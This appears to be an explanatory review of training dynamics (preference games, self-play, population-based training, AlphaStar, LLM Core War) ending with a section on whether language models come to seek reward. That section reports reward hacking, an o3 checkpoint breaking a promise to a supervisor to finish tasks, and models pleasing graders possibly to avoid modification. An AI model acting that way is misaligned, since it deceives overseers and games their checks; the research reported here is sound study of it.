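In the three-answer cycle, the solution is to give each answer equally often, which wins half the time against every opponent. A policy that always answers A wins only a third of the time against one that always answers C. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that a policy with only one answer can't reflect a lack of consensus. Liu and colleagues prove that, without a penalty, the equilibrium policy gives more than one answer exactly when there is no overall winner.

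A policy's worst-case win rate depends only on the policy and the judges' preferences, so this method has a fixed objective. Ordinary self-play, in which the policy trains against its current self, does not steadily raise this win rate. In the three-answer example, the worst-case win rate rises and falls as the policy cycles.

A penalty for leaving a reference policy can stop the circling, much as the penalty on the discriminator's slope does in GANs. Munos and colleagues prove that the penalized game has exactly one equilibrium. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a blend of itself and the reference. After T steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy is at most

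8/(τ²(T + 1))

where τ is the strength of the penalty. The proof assumes exact preferences and a separate adjustable probability for every possible response, neither of which holds for a language model. The bound is also loose when the penalty is weak. At τ = 0.1, it takes about 8,000 steps to guarantee a divergence of 0.1.

Munos and colleagues tested the method on text summaries, with a large language model as the judge. Their best version beat an ordinary RLHF policy 60 percent of the time, while pure self-play beat it 49 percent of the time. They caution that the methods used different learned models and untuned settings, so the test does not establish which is better. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) uses the same penalized game to train diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator.

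### Conditions that restore a fixed objective

The simplest solution is a reward model that can represent the judges' preferences everywhere. In the one-number example, adding a y² term would let the model match the utility curve exactly. Refitting it at a different y would then change nothing, so the feedback would have dimension zero. Wider networks and complete data histories plausibly helped in the experiments because they brought the reward model closer to representing the preferences everywhere. No reward model, however large, can do this if the preferences are cyclic.

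A less accurate reward model is enough if its errors do not affect the direction of the training step. The true gradient is the average of U(y)∇log π(y) over the policy's outputs, and training uses the average of r(y)∇log π(y) instead. The two are equal if the errors, r − U, are uncorrelated with ∇log π. Least-squares fitting guarantees this when the reward model includes an adjustable multiple of every component of ∇log π, a standard result called compatible function approximation. The intercept worked for this reason. When answers follow a bell curve, ∇log π is proportional to each answer's difference from the mean, and φy + c can match any multiple of that difference, while φy alone cannot. The guarantee applies to reward models fitted to ratings, and only approximately to Bradley–Terry fits. For a large policy, the reward model would also need at least as many adjustable parameters as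 the policy has.

Engineers must also refit the reward model often enough. Suppose they use the reward model with an intercept but let the policy take many steps between refits, so that y moves by T times the fitted slope each round. Each round then multiplies the distance from the best point by 1 − T. At T = 0.5 the distance halves each round, at T = 1.5 the policy overshoots but still converges, and above T = 2 the policy moves further away each time. Adversarial training has the same need for separate timescales. Restarting the policy from the original model, as Wolf and colleagues recommend, prevents drift from building up over rounds, but does not by itself ensure that refits are frequent enough.

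Accounting for retraining also gives a fixed objective, the policy's score after the reward model is refit, as long as refitting on the same policy always produces the same reward model. This condition fails if the reward model keeps old data or continues from its previous parameters, because it then depends on earlier policies too. Keeping all the data can therefore make the scores more accurate but also make the objective depend on the training history.

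If preferences are cyclic, engineers can keep the objective constant by always comparing the policy with the same set of answers, but this may be a poor comparison. In the summarization test, Munos and colleagues also trained a policy to beat the original model, which never changed. That policy beat the original model 94 percent of the time but beat a policy trained with ordinary RLHF only 15 percent of the time. The RLHF policy beat the original model 99 percent of the time.

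All these conditions assume that the judges' preferences are stable. If judges come to like a style because the policy keeps using it, even a perfect reward model refitted at every step would be tracking preferences that the policy is changing.

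## Training in populations

Engineers can also train a population of many models at once. Whether this creates environmental feedback depends on how they score the models. If every model takes the same fixed test, the scores give a fixed ranking, and copying the best models raises the population's scores. If the models play against each other, each model's score depends on which others are in the population. There may then be no consistent ranking, so copying the winners may not improve the population.

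### A population with a fixed test

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced a method that uses a fixed test. Its purpose is to choose hyperparameters, the settings that gradient descent does not adjust, such as the learning rate. The loop has five steps:

1. Start several models with different hyperparameters.
2. Train each one for a while by gradient descent.
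3. Score each one on the measure that matters, such as accuracy on held-out data or average reward.
4. Overwrite low-scoring members with the weights and hyperparameters of high-scoring ones.
5. Change the copied hyperparameters at random and go back to step 2.

In one version, any member in the bottom 20 percent copies a random member of the top 20 percent, then multiplies each hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2.

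The score depends only on a member's own weights, so a member that scores 80 ranks above one that scores 70 in any population. The other members affect only the cut-offs for copying and being copied. When these cut-offs rise, every member needs a higher score to survive, but the order of the members stays the same. In the terms of Metz and colleagues, copying follows an optimization principle, and the test score is φ.

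The paper illustrates the benefit of copying with a two-parameter example. The score is 1.2 − θ₀² − θ₁², but gradient descent can't use it directly. One model can only shrink θ₀ and the other can only shrink θ₁. Both start at (0.9, 0.9), so each would end with a score of about 0.4 alone. If the weaker model copies the stronger one every four steps and slightly changes the direction in which it moves, they reach the maximum of 1.2. Most of the gain comes from the copying, because a model that copies weights with a small θ₀ can then shrink θ₁.

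Jaderberg and colleagues compared the method with random search over the same number of models. The method raised average performance from 93 to 106 percent of the human level on a set of 3D navigation and puzzle tasks, and from 147 to 181 percent on four Atari games. They also trained a population of 45 GANs. A GAN's losses are a poor guide to image quality, so they scored the images with a fixed classifier and copied the generator and discriminator together. The population was therefore ranked by a fixed standard, although each member consisted of two competing networks.

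### Why copying favors short-term gains

A fixed ranking of weights can still lead to a poor choice of hyperparameters, because the score reflects only what a setting has achieved so far. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) demonstrated this problem with learning rates in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*. Cutting the learning rate usually improves accuracy at once, but cutting it too early leads to a worse final model. When they trained populations of 50 image classifiers, members with low learning rates scored best in early comparisons and were copied over the rest. New networks that followed the resulting schedules averaged 71.7 percent accuracy, compared with 76.6 percent for a hand-tuned schedule.

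This is short-sighted because the test measures current accuracy, while engineers care about final accuracy. It involves no environmental feedback, since the test stays the same whatever the population does.

Dalibard and Jaderberg divide the population into groups to counter short-sightedness. One group still competes on current accuracy. In the others, a member's fitness depends on how fast a separate copy of its weights improves when trained with the hyperparameters of the next group down. This raised accuracy to 76.5 percent. But this second kind of fitness is the sum of a member's comparisons with others in its group, and each comparison uses only the parts of the two training curves that cover similar accuracies. These parts can differ from pair to pair, so the comparisons may not be consistent with a single ranking. Fitness can therefore depend on the rest of the population again.

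*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) keeps the fixed test and changes how often members copy each other. Frequent copying locks in low learning rates and fills the population with near-identical members, while rare copying wastes computation on poor ones. The researchers divided 32 agents into four groups, the slowest of which copied once for every 50 rounds of copying in the fastest. A fast-group agent that falls behind a slow-group agent can take its weights and hyperparameters. A slow-group agent can take only the weights of a fast-group agent, which protects the slow groups from short-sighted settings. This gave higher long-term rewards than the original method on simulated robots. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) instead restarts training periodically, giving half the members new random weights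 and the other half a shrunken, noisy version of their old ones.

### When members play each other

Now suppose that members earn their scores by playing rock–paper–scissors against each other, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Let r, p and s be the shares of the population that play rock, paper and scissors. The average payoffs are

rock: s − p, paper: r − s, scissors: p − r

With 60 percent rock, 30 percent paper and 10 percent scissors, these come to −0.2, 0.5 and −0.3, so paper spreads.

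One number cannot describe this environment. Rock earns 0 in a population of 60 percent rock, 20 percent paper and 20 percent scissors, and also in one that is half paper and half scissors, but paper earns 0.4 in the first and −0.5 in the second. Two payoffs are enough, because the three add up to zero and the third can be calculated from the other two.

The population's average payoff is

r(s − p) + p(r − s) + s(p − r) = 0

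whatever the shares are, because one player's win is another's loss. Under the replicator equation, the shares circle the even mix forever, as the policy did when judges' preferences formed a cycle.

However, a population whose average payoff is zero may be improving rather than cycling. Suppose that each player has a skill a and earns the difference between its own skill and its opponent's. Its average payoff is a − ā, where ā is the population's average skill. The feedback passes through one number, ā, and a rise in ā lowers every player's payoff equally. Selection therefore raises skill while the average payoff stays at zero. Biologists call the need to keep improving just to hold one's place the Red Queen hypothesis, after a character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay where she is.

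The same ambiguity affects self-play, in which an agent trains against itself or its earlier versions. An agent wins half its games against an exact copy of itself, whether or not it has improved. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes the danger as forgetting, in which the agent learns to beat its current self but loses the ability to beat an older version, and may end up "chasing its tail".

### Elo ratings as a test of dimension

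Chess players use Elo ratings to measure skill, and AI researchers have adopted them for agents. Elo applies the Bradley–Terry formula, on a different scale, to the players' ratings R_A and R_B:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

A 100-point rating lead gives a 64 percent chance of winning. The favorite depends only on the sign of R_A − R_B. An optimization principle must meet this same condition for every pair, with the rating as φ.

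The formula also implies that the player with the higher rating does better against any mix of opponents. For each mix, there is a threshold rating above which a player wins more than half its games. The population affects players' prospects only through this threshold, and raising it makes winning harder for everyone. Elo therefore assumes that feedback is effectively one-dimensional and monotone. Researchers can calculate ratings for any game, but if the assumption is false, the ratings will predict some results badly, so researchers can use these errors to test the assumption.

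Suppose A beats B 70 percent of the time, B beats C 70 percent of the time, and C beats A 60 percent of the time. If each pair plays equally often, the best-fitting ratings put A about 23 points above B, and B about 23 points above C.

| Match | Elo prediction | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 53% | 70% |
| B beats C | 53% | 70% |
| A beats C | 57% | 40% |

The ratings even favor the wrong player in the last match. They also depend on who is in the pool. If nine more copies of C join, B overtakes A, because B beats C and A does not. In pure rock–paper–scissors, all three ratings are equal, so Elo predicts an even chance for each pairing, even though the same player always wins it.

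In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues found a discrepancy of this kind in a complex video game. They compared several training methods in a simplified setting with one map and one type of army. Plain self-play gave agents a high Elo rating against a set of test agents, but also made them more likely to lose to some of their own past versions. If the agents had improved along a single scale, those with high ratings would also have had good records against all their past versions.

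Ratings can also decide which agents survive. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag, in which two teams try to steal each other's flag. The agents learned from thousands of simultaneous matches with teammates and opponents from the same population, mostly of similar skill. Meanwhile, the copying loop from 2017 adjusted both the hyperparameters and the reward each agent gave itself for events such as picking up a flag. The loop now scored agents by their estimated chance of beating another member of the population instead of by a fixed test.

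That estimate came from Elo ratings, and the threshold for copying was 70 percent, equivalent to a rating gap of about 147 points. Copying based on ratings can't form a cycle at any one moment, even if the game itself contains cycles. However, an agent may copy a higher-rated one that it usually beats, as C would if it copied A in the example above.

The trained agents were much stronger than people, with teams of two agents capturing an average of 16 more flags per game than teams of two humans. But when two professional game testers practised against the agents on a single complex map, they learned the agents' usual routes, planned around them, and were winning consistently within six hours. On maps that changed every game, they won only 25 percent of the time after 12 hours. A rating from games against many opponents is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will do against someone who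 has studied it.

### Exploitability and old opponents

The usual measure of this weakness is exploitability, the best average payoff any opponent can achieve against a policy. In rock–paper–scissors, a policy that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1. A mix of 60 percent rock, 30 percent paper and 10 percent scissors has an exploitability of 0.5, because an opponent who always plays paper averages that payoff. An even mix has an exploitability of 0. Like the worst-case win rate in the previous section, exploitability is a fixed function of the policy. In symmetric zero-sum games such as this one, it is zero exactly when the policy is a Nash equilibrium strategy.

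Self-play does not always reduce exploitability. If each new agent learns the best response to the previous one, the agents keep moving around the cycle, and each has an exploitability of 1.

Fictitious play replaces the latest opponent with an equal mix of all previous ones. Suppose that the first agent plays rock and that, when two replies are equally good, a new agent picks the one its predecessor did not play. The agents then play

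rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock, paper, paper, paper

and so on in threes. The newest agent still cycles, and its exploitability is always 1. But the mix of all the agents so far approaches the even mix, and after n agents its exploitability is exactly 1/n. As Vinyals and colleagues note, this mix converges to a Nash equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game. The improvement belongs to the whole collection, so an engineer who keeps only the newest agent may gain nothing. With a different rule for ties, the mix's exploitability can also rise temporarily.

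In policy-space response oracles (PSRO), as summarized in *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), each round trains an approximate best reply to a mix of the existing policies, adds it to the population, and calculates a Nash equilibrium among the members to use as the next mix. In rock-paper-scissors, if the population starts with only rock, the first reply is paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is always to play paper, so the next reply is scissors. With all three in the population, the equilibrium is to play each equally often, and no reply can beat it.

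In this example, the exploitability of PSRO's mix is 1 with rock alone, 1 with rock and paper, and 0 with all three. The lowest exploitability that any mix of the same members can achieve is 1, then 1/3 (at one part rock to two parts paper), then 0. This minimum can't rise while engineers keep old members unchanged, because adding a member only adds possible mixes. It is very hard to calculate in a large game, since that would require finding the best reply to every mix. Engineers can train an opponent to exploit a policy, but if that opponent fails, a better one might still succeed.

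Prioritized fictitious play, which Vinyals and colleagues used, gives more games to opponents that the agent finds difficult. Let l_j be the agent's rate of loss to opponent j. If each opponent's share of the games is proportional to l_j, the expected training step is

−Σ l_j∇l_j / Σ l_j = −∇(½Σ l_j²) / Σ l_j

This passes the rescaling test. While the pool of opponents stays fixed, the agent minimizes the sum of its squared loss rates. By this measure, an agent that loses 30 percent of its games against each of two opponents does better than one that loses 10 percent against the first and 50 percent against the second, although their average loss rates are equal. The objective changes when new opponents join the pool.

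### The AlphaStar league

DeepMind found that even fictitious play did not produce strong agents in StarCraft II, where players build armies from units that counter one another. Its solution was a league in which some agents exist only to expose weaknesses in others. The league had 12 learning agents:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, played against past members of the league and current main agents, and met difficult opponents more often.
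- Three main exploiters played only against the current main agents.
- Six league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole.

The exploiters periodically returned to their starting parameters, which came from imitating human games. A main exploiter only has to find a strategy that beats the current main agents, so it need not be good in general. Training one is therefore a practical but incomplete way to check whether those agents can be exploited.

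Training lasted 44 days and added almost 900 players to the league. The final agents ranked above 99.8 percent of ranked human players. Two measurements suggest the agents were not simply cycling. The main exploiters became less successful over time. Vinyals and colleagues also calculated a Nash equilibrium among all the league's players at each stage, and it gave most of its weight to recent ones. One player entered the equilibrium on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents had completely surpassed it. In a persistent cycle, old players would keep their weight because each would still beat some of the newer ones.

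AlphaStar's matches on the public server are evidence about strategies the league had found. Human opponents didn't know which player was AlphaStar, so they could not practise against it as the testers did in Capture the Flag. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these matches do not directly measure how exploitable the agents are when someone plays them repeatedly.

### Language models that write competing programs

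Kumar and colleagues used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to study similar dynamics in Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. In each round, the model writes and modifies warriors, and the search keeps the best one of each behavioral type, defined by how much memory a warrior uses and how many processes it starts. The round's champion joins the opponents for later rounds. A warrior's fitness depends on how long it survives and how few others are still alive, so it changes with the opponents.

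As a baseline, they evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 warriors written by people. Optimizing against one fixed opponent produced specialists. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3 percent of the human-written ones, but a single warrior did so against only 27.9 percent on average.

They then ran the full method from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions on 317 human-written warriors. On average, champions from later rounds beat or tied with a larger share of the human-written warriors. This share is a fixed measure of progress because the human-written warriors never change, and they were not used in training.

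Kumar and colleagues also counted cycles in which one champion beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. Training against up to ten previous champions instead of only the latest one reduced the number of cycles by 77 percent. However, performance against human-written warriors rose even with only the latest champion as an opponent. Selection can therefore improve overall skill even while champions beat one another in cycles, because a strategy's results can depend on both overall skill and rock–paper–scissors matchups.

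Champions from different runs also became more alike in how they performed against human-written warriors, though not in their code. The trend was weak and appeared only across many runs. Part of the slowdown within a run results from the method itself, because each new champion makes up a smaller share of a growing list of opponents.

### Searching for many strategies

If no strategy is best against every opponent, engineers may prefer to collect many good ones. This matters for red teaming, in which testers look for prompts that make a model produce harmful output. Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* that most such searches hold the target fixed and therefore find only attacks on that target.

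The method alternates between evolving red and blue strategies. It evolves a varied set of red strategies against fixed blue ones, then selects some of the red strategies as opponents and evolves blue strategies against them. The two sides' scores always add up to 1, so a high score can mean a good strategy or a weak opponent.

One study compared four ways to select the next opponents: by behavior, at random, and by two methods that first hold a tournament between the new strategies and the old opponents. One tournament method ranks the old opponents by how well they do against each new strategy, then picks new strategies that produce different rankings. This is closely related to feedback dimension. If skill were a single scale, every new strategy would produce the same ranking and there would be no variety to select, so different rankings show that one rating per opponent is not enough.

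In Pong, a cat-and-mouse game and a game with several pursuers and evaders, selection based on a tournament produced better and more varied strategies than the original behavioral method. The disadvantage is that it needs more computation, because every new strategy has to play every old opponent.

### A language model that sets its own questions

Self-play can also supply a language model with training questions. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) use a single model in two roles. It writes a question as the challenger and several answers as the solver, and a fixed reward model scores the answers. The solver's advantage for an answer is that answer's score minus the average score for the question, as in GRPO but without dividing by the standard deviation. The challenger's reward is the negative of the average score, so it learns to write questions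 that the solver answers badly.

The reward for a given answer to a given question never changes, but the mix of questions depends on the model. If a separate challenger found the worst question for every version of the solver, the solver would have the fixed objective of maximizing its average score on its worst question, as in training against worst-case inputs. That would be a poor objective, because meaningless or impossible questions also get low scores. After 1,500 training steps, one question was to create a new programming language, with a compiler, in under 1,000 characters. A penalty for moving away from the original model discourages meaningless questions. In the actual method, the challenger and solver also share all their parameters, so a step that improves the challenger can change the solver too.

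Even with the penalty, some runs degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most questions in Python code, whether or not that helped. Kuba and colleagues therefore had the original model grade the quality of each exchange, and added the grade to both players' rewards. The two rewards then add up to twice the quality grade instead of zero, so the players compete over difficulty but are both rewarded for quality. Kuba and colleagues found that, with this change, training could continue effectively indefinitely.

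They tested the method on a model with three billion parameters and used another language model to compare the trained model's answers with those of the original. An unchanged model would win about a third of these comparisons, because ties count separately.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO on existing questions | 40.9% |
| Self-play, zero-sum | 40.1% |
| Self-play with quality grade | 40.6% |
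| GRPO, then zero-sum self-play | 40.0% |
| GRPO, then self-play with quality grade | 43.1% |

Self-play without any training questions did about as well as ordinary training with them, and self-play with the quality grade improved results a little more when it followed ordinary training. This second stage raised the win rate from 28.7 to 46.3 percent on a set of open-ended conversational questions, but lowered performance on a set of typical chatbot requests. Kuba and colleagues suggest that the challenger's questions were too orderly to resemble what users ask.

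## What a maximized training quantity says about the trained system

People often slide from "we trained this model to maximize reward" to "this model maximizes reward". That runs together three separate claims about a quantity such as reward:

- Training raises it.
- The trained system scores high on it in the situations it met during training.
- The system pursues it, meaning that it does whatever it expects to raise the quantity, including in unfamiliar situations.

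An agent can earn a high reward in training without learning to pursue what the reward was given for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known game-playing agent whose designers rewarded it for collecting a coin, which they always placed at the right-hand end of the level. After training, the agent scored high, but it had learned to run right, not to look for the coin.

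The coin agent is a counterexample to the claim that a fixed training objective is good evidence that a system pursues the quantity it was trained to maximize. It leaves open whether a system can pursue a quantity without having had a fixed objective in training. Language models need separate treatment because they can represent far more about their own training than a simple game-player can.

### Turner's argument about reward

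Some writers on AI risk used to assume that reinforcement learning, almost by definition, produces systems that pursue reward. Alex Turner disputed this in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward over doing the task when it can't have both. An agent trained to eat pizza, for example, would have to give up the pizza to get the reward.

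In REINFORCE, each output y contributes r(y)∇log π_θ(y) to the gradient estimate, so the reward r(y) only scales the change in the parameters. The policy doesn't receive the reward as an input, and nothing in the formula requires the policy to represent it. A high reward strengthens whatever computation produced the output, and that computation may be about pizza, coins or the right-hand side of the screen. Training can strengthen the pursuit of reward itself only if the policy sometimes pursues reward and gets more reward when it does.

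Turner concluded that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. The argument supports only the weaker claim that the pursuit of reward does not follow from the algorithm. Training might still produce it, depending on which strategies the policy tries and how well they do.

Critics replied that some agents plan. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess and Go, searches ahead for moves that lead to a predicted win, so it pursues winning by design. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay's claims to policy gradient methods that learn without a world model for planning, such as PPO and REINFORCE.

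Other critics found the word "target" ambiguous, since a learning algorithm can have a target that the policy it produces does not share. *Two notions of a goal* similarly distinguishes the state an agent aims at from the measure of success that shaped the agent. After training ends, the agent still chooses actions, but the measure no longer changes the agent.

The fact that language models cheat to get reward does little on its own to settle whether they pursue it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, argues that treating cheating as proof confuses reward-hacking with reward-seeking. Reward-hacking is doing something the designers did not intend that earns a high reward, while reward-seeking is reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on the answer. The boat in a racing game that went in circles collecting points was hacking, but it had no concept of reward to reason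 with. A model that could cheat on a programming test, and refrains only because it expects a grader to notice, is seeking reward without hacking.

### One reward, several motives

The research group Geodesic used a small mathematical model to show why a fixed reward can leave motives undetermined. In the model, a policy's behavior comes from several patterns of reasoning. Under the ordinary gradient, these patterns compete in the same way as separate answers to a question. Each pattern's logit changes at a rate equal to the pattern's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average.

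If a pattern that aims to help the user and one that aims to please the grader lead to the same behavior in training, they earn the same reward. The one that starts out more common then becomes even more common, as happens with the more common of two correct answers. Geodesic ran the model from three starting mixes. The success rates during training were indistinguishable, but only the run in which the helpful pattern was more common at the start turned out well in new situations. The "Alice" and "Bob" experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues produced a similar result in a real language model.

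A trained model might have an aim other than pleasing the grader or helping the user. Reward is a plausible aim because it is simple and leads to high scores without unnecessary intermediate reasoning. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several other aims share these advantages.

Even when one strategy earns more than another, the objective alone does not determine how the model will behave when training stops. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts at a task succeed 80 percent of the time and cheating always works. Suppose a policy starts with 20 percent honest attempts, 5 percent cheating and 75 percent failure. The average reward is 0.21, so the honest logit rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.59 = 0.118 and the cheating logit at 0.05 × 0.79 ≈ 0.04. Honest attempts become more common first because the policy tries them more often. If the mix later reaches 95 percent honest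 and 5 percent cheating, the average reward is 0.81. Honest attempts now earn slightly less than average, and cheating starts to replace them. Stopping training early or late would therefore produce very different models, even with the same objective.

### Traits that the reward does not target

The Price equation, which Frank used to compare selection with training, gives a more general account of what spreads alongside high reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer derive it for language models in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. Let s(y) measure how strongly an output y shows some trait, such as politeness, and let T be the average of s over the policy's outputs. Suppose that a training step multiplies the probability of each output by ω(y). The new probabilities must also add up to 1, so ω has an average of 1 over the old outputs. Writing E for that average,

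ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] = E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

A trait spreads if outputs that show it tend to become more probable, for whatever reason.

Suppose that 30 percent of a model's answers are correct and polite, 10 percent correct and blunt, 20 percent wrong and polite, and 40 percent wrong and blunt. A training step that rewards only correctness multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.5 and of every wrong one by 2/3. The share of polite answers still rises from 50 to about 58 percent. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer call this hitchhiking, and compare it to the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev's experiment with silver foxes. Belyaev bred only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

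The main experiment used a model with half a billion parameters, trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question had four options and, except in a control condition, a hint from a user, such as "My guess is B". The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, whether or not the answer matched the hint. Hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the condition. Each run lasted 100 training steps, with three random seeds per condition.

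They then tested every model on 512 questions with wrong hints. To separate the effect of a hint from ordinary mistakes, they compared how often the model chose a given wrong option when the hint suggested it and when the hint suggested a different wrong option. By the end of training, models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. In the runs with less reliable hints, and in the control, changing the hint then made almost no difference to the model's answers.

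These models are a good reason not to infer from a fixed training objective that the trained system pursues it. Expected accuracy was the same function of the parameters throughout training, yet the models that learned to copy would get nearly every test question wrong. Unlike the foxes' ears, though, copying itself earned reward. With four options, guessing is right a quarter of the time, so copying a hint that is right half the time doubles the score. Working out the answer would have scored higher, but the model was small and could write at most 16 tokens per response. If a system was pursuing correct answers but couldn't do the arithmetic and had learned to trust hints, it would also have followed the wrong ones. So the experiment shows that high scores in training need not carry over to the test, but it cannot by itself rule out that the models were pursuing correct answers badly.

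The Price estimates matched the measured changes to within 0.033 on a scale where 1 means always copying. This is less impressive than it sounds, because calculating ω requires the model from after the step, so the equation accounts for a change that has already happened. Reflection's forecasts used measurements from before training.

If the score of a given output can change, the equation gains a second term, E[ωΔs]. This term matters to anyone who hopes to find a motive inside a network. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer tracked 15 internal features of a larger model while it learned to solve word problems. For one feature, training favored outputs that activated it strongly, but the same outputs also came to activate it less. The second effect was larger, so the feature's average level fell. An engineer who watched only the average would conclude that training had selected against the feature.

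### Do language models come to pursue reward?

If a model pursues what its grader rewards, changing its beliefs about the grader should change its behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, tests this prediction. The researchers changed the model's beliefs by training it further on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treat a claim about the grader's preferences as true. Stating those preferences in the prompt does not work well, because a capable model may disbelieve them or recognize a test.

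They made two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers one way of writing a loop in Python and that users prefer another, and the other copy learned the reverse. If f is the first way of writing a loop, then

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when users prefer f

Using two copies rules out the simpler explanation that the documents merely made f more familiar, since both copies would then use it more and the gap would stay near zero. Other versions of the experiment replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law.

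They applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from various stages of a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap trended upward during the run. Gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and the law, changed comparatively little, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

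Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could not complete the task without it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke it if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
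|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it was given any documents, so nearly all of the gap between its two copies comes from the one given documents in which the grader rewards honesty. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its starting level, probably because both discuss honesty at length. The gap is therefore more informative than either copy's rate alone.

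The method also gave sensible results for models whose tendencies the researchers knew. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A second model had learned a weaker tendency to hack, and its gap changed far less.

The late checkpoint seems to pursue, to a considerable degree, whatever it believes the grader rewards. This is evidence against the more confident readings of Turner's essay, but it does not refute the core argument, because the tendency was much weaker at first and grew during training. It also does not show that the model values reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that a model that pleases graders to avoid modification would produce the same gap. They also consider reward-seeking specific to the kind of situation a model is in, so a model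 may seek reward in programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

The result may not extend to other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training with verifiable rewards, but did not find the effect. This was a project for a training course, and one failed replication on a different model does not overturn the o3 result, but it does suggest that a verifiable reward is not enough to produce reward-seeking.

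How varied the training is may be one factor in whether a system learns to seek reward. *Physics of RL* (2026) explores this with a simplified model in which each attempt at a task uses either reasoning about reward or habits specific to that task. The approach that succeeds more often becomes more common, and each approach improves with use. On a single task, reward-seeking can win if it starts with a large enough lead or improves fast enough to overtake the habits.

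If an engineer spreads a fixed amount of training over 100 tasks, a habit that helps with only one of them gets a hundredth of the practice, while reward-seeking, or asking what a grader would accept, may help with all of them. In simulations, more varied training favored reward-seeking as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and carried over between tasks at least as well as the task-specific habits did. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more tasks it needed to win out over those habits, and the relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales.

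The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic. For instance, it assumes that every attempt at a task relies either purely on local habits or purely on reasoning about reward, and that improving the habits does nothing for the attempts that reason about reward. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward. Task variety should therefore favor general skills of every kind, and it should favor reward-seeking only if that is one of the useful ones.

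Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a given amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. If that is right, an engineer can better predict what a model will pursue from the range of its training tasks than from whether its objective was fixed. Both o3 checkpoints came from the same run, so the kind of objective is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

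### Goals without a fixed objective

A system can also pursue a quantity without any fixed objective in its training. A route planner pursues short routes by searching a map for the shortest path, though nobody trained it. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so a policy's expected score depended on an opponent that changed with every update. Its search still looks for winning moves, because the rule for who wins a game stayed the same and that was enough to give the search a target.

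Systems that do not search explicitly are harder to judge. The agents in DeepMind's StarCraft league and in Capture the Flag trained without a fixed opponent and won most of their games against people. But the Capture the Flag agents kept to their usual routes when two testers learned to exploit them. Their win rates were evidence of skill, but not of fully pursuing winning, because a system that did so would have adapted.

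Evolutionary theory offers a weaker sense in which something can be a maximizer without a fixed objective. Let X_opt(E) be the type with the highest fitness in environment E, and let E_X again be the environment that X creates. Gyllenberg and colleagues define an evolutionary rest point as a type X* for which

X_opt(E_X*) = X*

Driving on either side of the road meets this condition where that side is the convention, although no function ranks one side above the other. The same is true of a policy that has stopped changing during self-play and can't do better against its current self by changing.

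Coming to rest is necessary, but Gyllenberg and colleagues also require fitness to curve downwards around the resident in every direction. If it curves upwards in every direction, the resident is at a fitness minimum, and every slightly different type can invade.

Even a true maximum may reveal little about the trained system. In the one-number example of a retrained reward model, every answer scored zero at the point where the policy stopped changing. The policy therefore had the highest possible score in the environment it had created, but any alternative policy would have scored the same there.

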